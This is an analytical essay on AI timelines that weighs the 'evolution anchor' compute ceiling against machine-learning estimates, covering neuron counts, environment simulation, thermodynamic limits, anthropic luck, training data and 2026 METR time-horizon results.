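The evolution anchor has some relevance to the near future even if developers never come close to 10^43, but much less than the thought experiment suggests. The critic objected that the thought experiment relied on a gap of only one order of magnitude, which ordinary improvements to an algorithm might close. Lowering a ceiling from 40 orders of magnitude away to 20 raises the chance that the true requirement lies within the next one only from 2.5% to 5%. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty about how compute affects current systems.

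### Which orders of magnitude gain

When a forecaster learns that high requirements are unlikely, the rule used so far spreads the probability she had given them proportionally over the remaining possibilities, which raises the probability of the nearest OOMs. A reviewer of Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* disputed this step. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* argues that a trillion times more compute would probably have been enough in 2020. The reviewer asked why showing how to make a product for a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be made for a million. A reader who had doubted that current methods would ever work might now give them a good chance at 12 OOMs but see no reason to expect success at six.

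Kokotajlo replied with an example about a bridge. Suppose you overhear that someone is building one near his hometown, and you guess that it will take anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel. You then look up the longest bridge in the world, which took 450,000 tons. You would rule out the larger values and spread their probability over all the smaller ones, rather than conclude that the local bridge will take almost 450,000 tons. With a log-uniform prior, the chance of needing less than 10,000 tons would rise from 29% to 55%.

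Another participant showed that when an outcome is ruled out, spreading its probability over the remaining outcomes in proportion can give the wrong answer. In the example, you toss two fair coins and score 1 if the first is heads. If the first is tails, you score 2 when the second is heads and 3 when it is tails. A score of 1 therefore has a 50% chance, and 2 and 3 have 25% each. If you then see that the second coin is heads, you can rule out a 3. Rescaling in proportion would raise the chance of a 1 to 67%. But the tosses are independent, so the chance of a 1 is still 50%, and all the probability from 3 should go to 2.

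Kokotajlo pointed out that this is still deleting and rescaling, because seeing heads on the second coin also rules out half of the ways to score 1. The participant agreed, but said that a forecaster has to know which possibilities the evidence rules out before rescaling. A small requirement might depend on current methods combining in some unexpectedly powerful way, and an argument about 12 OOMs might not be evidence about that. The participant thought the chance of a small requirement should increase somewhat, but by less than full rescaling would raise it.

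The mixed forecast can show how much the choice matters for evolution's ceiling. Start with a floor of 10^26.7, a ceiling of 10^60 and 70% trust in the ML estimate. The forecaster then learns that 10^43 would be enough. She can rescale everything in proportion, or she can hold her trust in the ML estimate at 70%, as with the first coin, and rescale only the fallback:

| Requirement, FLOP | Before, ceiling 10^60 | Rescale everything | Hold trust at 70% |
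|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^30 | 3% | 3.5% | 6% |
| 10^30 to 10^35 | 75% | 88% | 79% |
| 10^35 to 10^43 | 7% | 8.5% | 15% |
| Above 10^43 | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Rescaling everything raises her trust in the ML estimate from 70% to 83%, because the lower ceiling rules out much of what could have happened if the estimate were wrong. If she keeps her trust at 70%, all the probability freed by the lower ceiling stays in the fallback. Keeping it fixed seems closer to right here, because a better count of the worms alive 500 million years ago is almost no evidence about whether a scaling law will hold for another ten OOMs, just as the second coin is no evidence about the first.

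Kokotajlo also argued, without relying on rescaling, that the probability should not drop sharply just below 12 OOMs, because the case for 12 is almost as strong for 11 and nearly as strong again for 10. He thought that someone who gives 12 OOMs an 80% chance of being enough should give nine at least 50% and six at least about 25%. He considered anyone who puts more than 60% between seven and 12 OOMs overconfident. This argument works well for his own ceiling, because the projects he describes would lose only a little if they had a tenth of the compute. It is weaker for the evolution anchor, because an artificial evolution with a hundred-millionth of nature's computation might be hopeless even if the full amount would succeed.

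### When a distant ceiling makes machine-learning estimates look low

The answer to the critic can now take a more exact form. An ML estimate looks too low, in the plain sense of being more likely too low than not, when the chance that the requirement exceeds its upper end is more than 50%. Let w be a forecaster's trust in the estimate and 10^T its upper end. If the rest of the probability follows a log-uniform prior, the condition is:

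(1 − w) × (C − T) ÷ (C − F) > 1/2

The fraction (C − T) ÷ (C − F) is always below 1, so the condition can never hold when w is 50% or more. A forecaster who thinks the ML range more likely right than wrong should not conclude that it is probably too low because of any ceiling, however high. At lower levels of trust, the ceiling has to exceed a certain value. With a floor of 10^26.7 and an ML range that ends at 10^35, those values are:

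| Trust in the ML estimate | Ceiling needed, log-uniform | Ceiling needed, uniform in the logarithm of the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^43.3 | 10^45.9 |
| 30% | 10^55.8 | 10^68.9 |
| 40% | 10^76.5 | 10^135.5 |
| 50% or more | No ceiling is high enough | No ceiling is high enough |

A ceiling of 10^41 or 10^43 does not meet the condition, even for someone who puts no trust in the ML estimate. A ceiling of 10^60 meets it if trust is below one-third under the log-uniform prior, or below about 25% under the other prior. Someone that sceptical would be unlikely to use the estimate.

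A forecaster may care about a risk with a probability below 50%. At 70% trust, the chance that the requirement exceeds 10^35 is 15% with a ceiling of 10^43 and 23% with a ceiling of 10^60. The chance cannot exceed 30% at any ceiling, because the other 70% of the probability lies inside the ML range.

The calculation also assumes that evolution sets the lowest ceiling the forecaster accepts. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's ceiling of about 3 × 10^35, or Barnett's of 10^40, already has a lower one, so raising evolution's total from 10^43 to 10^60 makes no difference to them. But both of those ceilings rest on judgments about machine learning. Someone who suspects that ML estimates are generally too low has reason to doubt these ceilings too, and may be left with only evolution's.

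The figures above hold trust in the ML estimate fixed as the ceiling changes. That is reasonable if evolution's total grew because of computation that intelligence did not need, such as the activity of more worms. But if any successful search for intelligence would have to repeat the extra computation, an ML estimate that left it out would deserve less trust. With a ceiling of 10^60 and a log-uniform prior, lowering trust from 70% to 30% would raise the chance of a requirement above 10^35 from 23% to 53%. Raising the ceiling from 10^43 to 10^60 while trust stays at 70% adds only eight percentage points to that chance.

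## How large the evolutionary ceiling is

One blogger put the ceiling at 10^60 FLOP by estimating what it would take to simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom. Other estimates are 10^45, 10^47 and 10^51, and one revision came out slightly below Cotra's 10^41. Most of the spread comes from disagreement about whether to count only the activity of nerve cells, or also the animals' environment or the other planets where evolution may have failed.

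### A second count of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), published eight years before Cotra's report, estimated the number of neurons in the world, whereas Cotra counted worms. They assumed that each of an estimated 10^19 insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10^24, and multiplied by ten to account for all other animals. They intended this as a high estimate, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons.

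The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail matters. Very simple models take about 1,000 FLOP per second, and a realistic model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Modelling the parts of each cell separately would add three or four OOMs, while treating groups of neurons as single units could save two or three. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, 10^25 neurons would cost:

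| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Separate parts of each cell | about 10^10 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom express their result as the computing speed needed to finish the whole run in one year, which they put at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The top of that range matches the last row of the table, but the inputs they describe give a bottom of about 10^34 rather than 10^31.

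Cotra assigned a nematode 10^4 FLOP per second, or about 33 FLOP per second for each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans*. At that rate, the larger count of neurons gives about 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times her total. Estimates above that come from modelling each neuron in more detail. A forecaster who uses the most detailed model should also apply it to the human brain, which would raise the estimate of the brain's computation from 10^15 to about 10^21 FLOP per second. That would also raise the machine-learning estimates that Cotra based on brain size.

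### The cost of a world to evolve in

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, accepted Cotra's count of neurons but argued in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that she had left out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment. A program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network, and a simulation of evolution would likewise have to work out what the animals see, touch and eat. He thought this could add many orders of magnitude to the estimate, though he did not know how many.

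He offered as comparisons the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware that performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and weather forecasting, which uses far faster supercomputers. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such machines for the whole of evolution would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for a global simulation of the atmosphere, both negligible next to 10^41.

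Running Minecraft or a weather model takes negligible compute because each simulates a single, very coarse world. One machine running Minecraft could not give 10^21 worms an environment to respond to, and a weather model that divides the air into blocks kilometres wide contains nothing a worm would notice. The compute needed to simulate an environment depends on how many creatures need surroundings and how detailed those surroundings must be.

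Kokotajlo asked instead how good a simulated world could be without changing Cotra's total much. If the animals' neurons take 10^25 FLOP per second, another 4 × 10^24 for their surroundings adds only 40%. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets 8 × 10^9 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^10. A plot ten metres by ten gets about 10^12, which Kokotajlo compared to a high-end graphics card. He thought the physics would certainly be very detailed and probably good enough. Designers could also use a smaller planet, or move computation from empty areas to wherever the creatures were.

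One graphics card for every 100 square metres provides little computation per creature. With 10^21 worms on the planet, each plot holds about 200 million of them, and each worm's surroundings get around 4,000 FLOP per second, less than half of what its own neurons use. Giving every worm its own modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP per second, would raise the total to about 10^48 FLOP. Kokotajlo saw this difficulty but doubted that the worms mattered so much, and preferred to allow for about 10 billion human-sized creatures. Each would then get about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

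Sempere was not sure that the world would divide neatly into plots, because things move from one plot to another. A computer that simulates busy plots in detail and empty ones roughly must still keep them consistent, which takes memory as well as arithmetic. He suggested a world of separate rooms as one solution.

He also objected that a developer with enough compute could still be unable to use it in time. Evolution took 600 million years and each generation depends on the one before, so finishing in a year would mean running the process 600 million times faster than nature did. Adding machines does not necessarily speed up a sequence of generations. Kokotajlo answered that the thought experiment was only about whether the computation would work, but agreed that a forecaster using the anchor to estimate a date would have to add the delay.

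Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress from machine learning, and that the compute needed to simulate weather and physics may not fall as quickly in later years. If better algorithms cut the compute for the neurons by a factor of 100,000, from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP, while the world still takes 4 × 10^40, the total falls by a factor of only 3.5, because nearly all the remaining compute goes to simulating the world. At 0.4 OOMs of growth a year, the smaller reduction would delay the date by about 11 years.

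Kokotajlo granted that this was plausible but said the anchor hardly affected anyone's forecast. Shah agreed that it mattered little, but complained that Kokotajlo's reply did not answer Sempere, who was addressing people who used the anchor as an upper bound on when AI would arrive.

In her report, Cotra thought that running the model would probably take more computation than running its world, because programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves. Supplying text takes almost no computation, and some abstract mathematical worlds might be rich but need little computation to run. Where creatures need other intelligent creatures to compete with, they can all be copies of one model. These are good reasons to think that AI can be trained without a world that takes a lot of computation, but they give weaker support to a claim about repeating evolution, where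 the world also contained plants, microbes and weather.

Misha Yagudin, another forecaster, suggested that if the omission added 10%, it would be within the precision of Cotra's model, while a doubling would be concerning, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of ten billion would be a disaster. Kokotajlo's plots add 40% to the estimate, and his graphics card for every worm multiplies it by ten million.

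### Simulating every atom

The figure of 10^60 comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. The essay accepts that neurons are the right thing to count when a person learns, because each signal can improve the brain's understanding of the world. Evolution, however, improves the DNA that builds the brain. An animal's thoughts affect evolution only by changing how many offspring it leaves, and its heart, its digestion and the weather also change that number. The essay concludes that a true upper limit should include all of these, starting at the level of molecules.

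The calculation assumes that simulating one atom for one second takes one FLOP:

10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The essay itself gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is a typing error. It also gives the number of atoms as 10^40, but its own factors multiply to 10^44.

Even the corrected figure is not a safe upper limit for the simulation. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP per atom is almost certainly too low, because atoms interact and the computation needed grows faster than the number of atoms. Standard molecular simulations also advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so one FLOP per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75. The factor of a million for the environment has no stated basis, and the Earth's atmosphere alone contains about 2 × 10^44 atoms, more than the essay allows for everything.

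The argument about DNA is right about how evolution works, but it doesn't show that a simulation must include molecules. Selection needs only variants and a way to rank them. Shulman and Bostrom assume that ranking designs for a mind would require simulating how the brain develops, learns and thinks. Digestion could be left out, because a computer runs on electricity and its designers don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy. Meandering Moose did not expect anyone to reach the limit either, and treated the exercise as a reason to be more uncertain about dates.

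### What sunlight allows

Erdil's 10^45 comes from the Earth's supply of sunlight, so he did not have to decide which parts of nature count as computation. The Landauer limit he used is k × T × ln 2 of heat for each bit of information erased, where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. Ahuja and Schmidt give his steps:

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules. The budget therefore allows about 10^47 erasures a year.
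3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which removes 2 OOMs.
4. Evolution probably needed 100 to 1,000 erasures for each FLOP, which removes 2 or 3 more.
5. Real physical systems operate far above the theoretical minimum, which removes 4 or 5.
6. Most of the energy did nothing for evolution, which removes 2 or 3.

The reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude and leave 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil used 10^36 FLOP a year, which comes to 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he agreed that the basic limit was very loose, but thought a loose limit was easier to justify for a process that nobody understands well.

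Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Cotra's upper limit of 10^41 FLOP. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, keeps the Earth's energy budget but converts joules into FLOP at the efficiency of a human being. People probably get more computation from a joule than the planet does on average, since about half of the incoming sunlight is reflected or absorbed by the atmosphere. They obtained upper limits of 2 × 10^40 FLOP counting all the energy in a person's food and 6 × 10^40 counting only the energy the brain uses. Their best guesses were between 10^37 and 10^38.

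The method as they describe it does not give these totals. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years, enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP at that rate. Subtracting Erdil's 2 or 3 OOMs for energy that did not contribute to evolution leaves between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, close to his own answer. Even with the larger reduction and the lowest estimate of the brain's speed that they cite, 10^12 FLOP per second, the limit is 2 × 10^41 FLOP.

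Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work in March 2024 as an unpolished draft, and the text does not explain the gap. The gap must come from other inputs in the spreadsheet or from a mistake. Until someone explains it, their revision is a poor reason to lower the ceiling.

The energy budget is a useful check on the original count. At the efficiency of a human brain, Cotra's 10^25 FLOP per second would take about 2 × 10^11 watts, less than two-millionths of the energy that reaches the Earth. Nervous systems could therefore have performed many times more computation than she assumed without exceeding that budget.

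Erdil's Landauer limit cannot rule out the 10^60 figure, because it applies to the computation that nature performed, and the 10^60 figure is for simulating nature on a computer. Ahuja and Schmidt note that a computer may need far more energy to imitate a natural process than the process itself uses. Simulating the Earth could therefore take more than the Earth's whole energy budget.

### Whether Earth was lucky

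All these totals describe one planet where evolution produced intelligence. Observers can only find themselves on such a planet, so evolution's success on Earth is little evidence of how often it succeeds elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there, just as people do on Earth. Carter (1983) had stated the general rule that scientists should allow for the fact that they are living organisms, just as they allow for the limits of their instruments.

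This selection effect matters for a ceiling because engineers cannot count on the same luck. If a planet like Earth had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving intelligence, repeating its history once would almost certainly fail, and repeating it a million times would take 10^47 FLOP. Nobody knows the odds, and Erdil worried that they could be low enough to make the estimate worthless.

John Schulman, an AI researcher, replied that a million separate searches are a poor substitute for one search that runs a million times longer. Erdil then used a model by the economist Robin Hanson to calculate how much longer a single search would have to run. In this model, intelligence requires N hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them in time T is proportional to T^N, as long as that chance is small. With ten hard steps,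 doubling the time makes success about a thousand times more likely.

From Hanson's estimate of how far apart civilizations are, Erdil inferred that life on a given planet had about a 10^-20 chance of producing one. Raising that to roughly even odds means lengthening the search by a factor of 10^(20/N):

| Hard steps | Extra OOMs | Ceiling if Earth used 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
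| 3 | 6.7 | about 10^48 |
| 6 | 3.3 | about 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |

Ahuja and Schmidt put the correction at no more than 6 orders of magnitude, which gives 10^47. A correction of that size is roughly what three hard steps imply, and three is the low end of the range Hanson finds plausible. The limit on the correction therefore depends on Hanson's model, and would disappear if intelligence needed only one enormously improbable event.

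The timing of evolution provides some evidence about the number of hard steps. Hanson compares them to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within an hour. Among burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes an hour and one that normally takes 100 hours will both have taken perhaps 15 minutes, and about the same amount of time will be left at the end. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, so the hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, and there cannot have been many. With seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did.

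If the overall odds are still 10^-20, ruling out a large number of steps makes the correction in the table larger, because each step must have been harder. The timing is mainly useful for showing which periods had few or no hard steps. Apes became human within several million years, which is too short for more than one hard step and probably too short for any. Erdil thought that no correction might be needed if general intelligence depends on what changed in that period, but he was unsure. Hard steps before the first neurons, such as the origin of life, would not require a correction either, because engineers start with working computers.

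Convergent evolution provides evidence about much of the time in between. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large brains, good memories and tool use separately from humans, and crows and elephants also became clever independently of our ancestors. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find every necessary innovation in their own ancestry, but not elsewhere. Abilities that evolved several times were therefore probably not flukes, at least among descendants of that worm-like animal.

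The evidence from animals doesn't rule out that human intelligence evolved by luck. Shulman's slides on the subject list three remaining explanations. Human intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such a worm, there may have been a hard step between clever animals and people, or the worm's nervous system may have happened to be unusually easy to extend. Nervous systems in the lineages he compares share one ancient origin, so their appearance could also have been very lucky. The absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence about how hard the step from clever animals to people was, because the first species to build a civilization may prevent others from evolving.

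*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how a hard step could have happened recently despite steady earlier progress. An easy part of intelligence evolves gradually alongside a crude version of a hard part. Then a proper version of the hard part appears by extraordinary luck, and the easy part is already developed enough to use it. This is possible, but the timing evidence counts against it, since the hard step would have to fall within the last few million years by coincidence.

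How much this matters also depends on an unresolved dispute in philosophy. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like themselves exist. Easy evolution produces vastly more observers, so the assumption implies that extreme luck is almost impossible, even before considering the fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. This doesn't favour easy evolution in advance, so the conclusion depends on the evidence from timing and clever animals, which Shulman and Bostrom think offers perhaps moderate support.

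### What evolution spent and what a search would need

The compute that evolution actually used is a different quantity from the least compute that a similar search would need, and only the latter puts a ceiling on the compute required for AI. Ahuja and Schmidt note that most critics do not separate the two.

| What the estimate counts | FLOP | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems like a nematode's | 10^41 | What evolution spent |
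| All neurons, in varying detail | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 | What evolution spent, at the cost of simulating it |
| The Earth's energy budget | 10^45 | The most that evolution could have spent |
| The same at human efficiency, as published | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 | The most that evolution could have spent |
| Neurons and a graphics card per 100 square metres | 1.4 × 10^41 | What a search would need if a coarse world is enough |
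| Neurons and a graphics card per worm | about 10^48 | What a search would need if every worm's surroundings matter |
| Atoms | 10^60 | What a search would need if the chemistry matters |
| Neurons, corrected for luck | up to about 10^47 | What a search would need if Earth was unusually fortunate |

Finding more worms would raise the estimate of how much compute evolution used, but would give no reason to think a search for intelligence needs more. Evidence that Earth was lucky to evolve intelligence would raise the estimate of how much compute an engineer would need, without changing the estimate for evolution.

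Proving that 10^60 FLOP would be enough would not show that 10^41 is too little. The higher figure would replace the lower one only if every search using less compute failed, and Meandering Moose assumed that molecular detail was necessary without arguing for it. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be one that copies nature as closely as possible. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight.

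Ahuja and Schmidt originally tried to estimate the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up after spending about 15 hours on that question and another five on how much compute such a world would take to run. They could not decide how detailed the world should be, how much land the creatures needed, or which uneventful periods of history a designer could skip. A smaller world also holds fewer organisms and so produces fewer mutations. They noticed too that any answer would depend on their guesses about what evolution needed rather than on what it did.

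That loss matters because the main attraction of the ceiling was that it required no theory of how to build a mind. Simulating the full history of Earth would certainly be sufficient, but it would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Each simplification reduces the compute needed and makes success less certain. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 already makes one very large simplification by leaving out the environment.

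Jennifer Lin, the reviewer who worried about paradigm shifts, also noted that engineers may lack a suitable set of possible designs to search, which evolution had. If the set contains no general intelligence, the search will fail however much compute it uses. Brains have complicated wiring that changes during life, and the rules that update their state seem more complex than those of artificial networks. Nobody knows how to define a set that is sure to include something like a brain and is still practical to search.

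### Shortcuts over natural selection

Several revisions raise the ceiling, but designers could also use much less compute than evolution did. Besides using smaller populations and cleaner tests, as Cotra had suggested, they could avoid many of the inefficiencies that Shulman and Bostrom describe. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Selection often worked against better brains, because they use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Evolution could also get stuck with a design that no small change would improve, where a person would see the problem and work around it.

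A designer might be able to judge how capable a creature is from a short test, which would take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings would probably remove many OOMs, but could not say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. A saving of 25 OOMs makes sense only against the top of their range. Subtracting it from 10^41 FLOP would leave 10^16 FLOP, which one good graphics card could perform in about three hours. They thought even a century of steady hardware improvement would not make a straightforward repetition of evolution feasible, and doubted that shortcuts would change that.

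Suppose a search keeps a million animals alive at a time and runs for 10^16 seconds. Each animal's brain performs 10^12 FLOP per second, a thousandth of Cotra's figure for a human, and simulating its surroundings takes another 10^12, about what a graphics card can provide. The total is 2 × 10^34 FLOP, nearly 7 OOMs below Cotra's ceiling, even though each animal's surroundings are far richer than those of her worms. This saving would fully offset the 6 OOMs for luck. But there is no evidence that a million animals would be enough, whereas evolution succeeded with far larger populations.

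The known shortcuts make a relevant ceiling of 10^60 hard to believe, since it would require molecular detail to be essential or Earth to have been extraordinarily lucky. They do not show that the ceiling is below 10^41. Corrections for the environment and for luck could each add several orders of magnitude, and shortcuts could remove as many or more. A central estimate of 10^41 still seems reasonable, with an uncertainty of at least 6 orders of magnitude in either direction.

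### Whether better language models make the search cheaper

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would lower the evolution anchor too. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that she let the anchor fall to as little as 0.001% of its 2020 level and that, under her assumptions, 30 years of progress would increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, 3.5 of them from better algorithms.

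Only some of those gains would help an evolutionary search. A network design that does the same work with fewer operations reduces the compute needed to run each simulated creature. Better training text would not help, because the creatures don't learn from text, and a better version of gradient descent would not speed up random mutation and selection. If none of the gains carried over, 30 years would bring 9.5 OOMs instead of 13.

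Developers could use gradient descent to train each creature, or ask a language model to propose promising designs instead of relying on random mutations. Either might save far more than 3.5 OOMs of compute. But the search would then depend on machine learning working well, so evolution's success would no longer be the main reason to expect the search to succeed. A forecaster who wants a ceiling that holds even if current methods fail should count all the gains from cheaper hardware and higher spending, but only those algorithmic gains that reduce the compute needed to run a network.

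## What machine-learning estimates may leave out

The total compute used by evolution is only a weak reason to think that machine-learning estimates are too low. Machine learning itself provides better reasons. An extrapolation can understate the compute needed if suitable data runs out, if long tasks are much harder to learn than short ones, if lower prediction error stops bringing useful abilities, or if training by trial and error takes far more compute than learning to predict text. Results from 2026 bear on all four possibilities, and the evidence is mixed.

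### Data and training environments

In the comments under Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, a reader who had built tests for language models complained that Cotra assumed suitable data would be available and gave too little attention to whether it would be. The reader thought GPT-3 was a lucky case, because people had already written an enormous amount of text and predicting the next word gave developers an obvious use for more compute. If text turned out to contain too weak a signal, developers would be stuck even if they had more chips.

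Kokotajlo replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion paying 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build environments and collect examples. The company would need to succeed for only one transformative task. People also become intelligent from ordinary life experience, so huge datasets can't be strictly necessary.

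The reader answered that the datasets people think of, such as translated documents and captioned videos, are the ones that were easy to make. People can learn from one lifetime of experience because evolution has already prepared their brains. The reader also suspected that most transformative tasks require the same general abilities. If so, having many tasks to choose from wouldn't help much.

Kokotajlo noted that Cotra had already set aside a 10% probability for requirements beyond the evolution anchor, and he read about half of that as covering data. Anyone more worried could raise the figure to 25%. But the reader wanted to know what data an AI would need and how anyone would get it, and adjusting a probability doesn't address that.

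Karnofsky agreed with the reader on most of these points. He thought missing datasets and environments could plausibly be a major obstacle, and he found this objection stronger than the ones Yudkowsky emphasized. He was still sympathetic to Cotra's overall numbers, and said he had held the same views when she drafted the report.

Human text would certainly run short for the largest extrapolations. The worked example in Epoch AI's Direct Approach needs several times 10^18 tokens. If eight billion people each produced 20,000 tokens a day in speech and writing, they would take about 50 years to reach 3 × 10^18, so models would have to write most of the training text.

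Generating training text needn't take much compute. A model uses about two FLOP per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one, so if a model of the same size wrote all the text, total compute would rise by a third. But if only one generated token in a thousand were worth keeping, total compute would rise more than 300-fold, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. The estimate therefore depends on what fraction of the generated text a model can learn something new from.

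A lack of useful text had not stopped progress by November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published that month, shows that prediction error kept falling across the company's main models since GPT-3.5, and fell faster in 2026 than before. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Developers could still have been running out of text, because better methods can hide a shortage of data for a while.

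The reader had also doubted that text contained enough signal for a model to learn physics, for example by working out textbook exercises whose answers appear at the back of the book. Results in mathematics have weakened this kind of doubt. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. But such scores come from reinforcement learning as well as text. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics because a computer can check many of the answers.

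Environments are harder to build where nobody can check success quickly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction. It summarizes tests from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, which measures task time horizons. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tests are a small sample, but they cover the kind of judgment that automated science would need and that developers cannot easily reward.

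### Long tasks

Cotra's estimate of training compute rises steeply with the training horizon, because a model that learns only from the final result of a year-long project needs a year of simulated work for each piece of feedback.

Mistakes also accumulate over long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that AI agents' failures often came more from trouble stringing many actions together than from lacking the skill for any single step. Suppose an agent has the same chance of ruining its work in each hour, and completes 16-hour tasks half the time. It would complete five-hour tasks about 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. An agent that completes long tasks half the time may therefore still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised for an afternoon.

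*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that models' horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months for six years. In METR's table of January 2026, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its test suite had too few tasks that long. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours.

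The uncertainty near that limit is large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had forecast that the best horizon would be around 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that forecast was much too low.

The November update from Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies on a report in The Information, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It reports that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated the same pace earlier in 2026 and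 predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons was easy to achieve for this reason, but the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place above 30 minutes.

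These results suggest that, at least for software, models don't need training signals as long as the tasks they learn to do. For a hypothetical trillion-parameter model that works at human reading speed and has a training horizon of nine hours, Cotra's formula gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, some 4,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. Unless a developer has secretly trained a model with close to that much compute, either models that finish day-long tasks must have learned mostly from much shorter signals, or the formula overstates the compute that longer signals require. Software may be a favourable case because programmers can test most pieces of a program as they write them, while starting a company offers fewer such checks.

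AI time horizons are shorter on real work than on METR's tests. The writer Ramez Naam analyzed the data OpenAI released in September 2026 on its own research tasks and concluded that the horizon had stayed flat from January to July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the same data as showing a general rise in success rates, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once.

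OpenAI published newer data in November. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents working without help improved between March and October as follows:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. Interpolating between the rows suggests it doubled about twice, which is close to METR's rate. This growth is hard to reconcile with a flat trend over the whole year.

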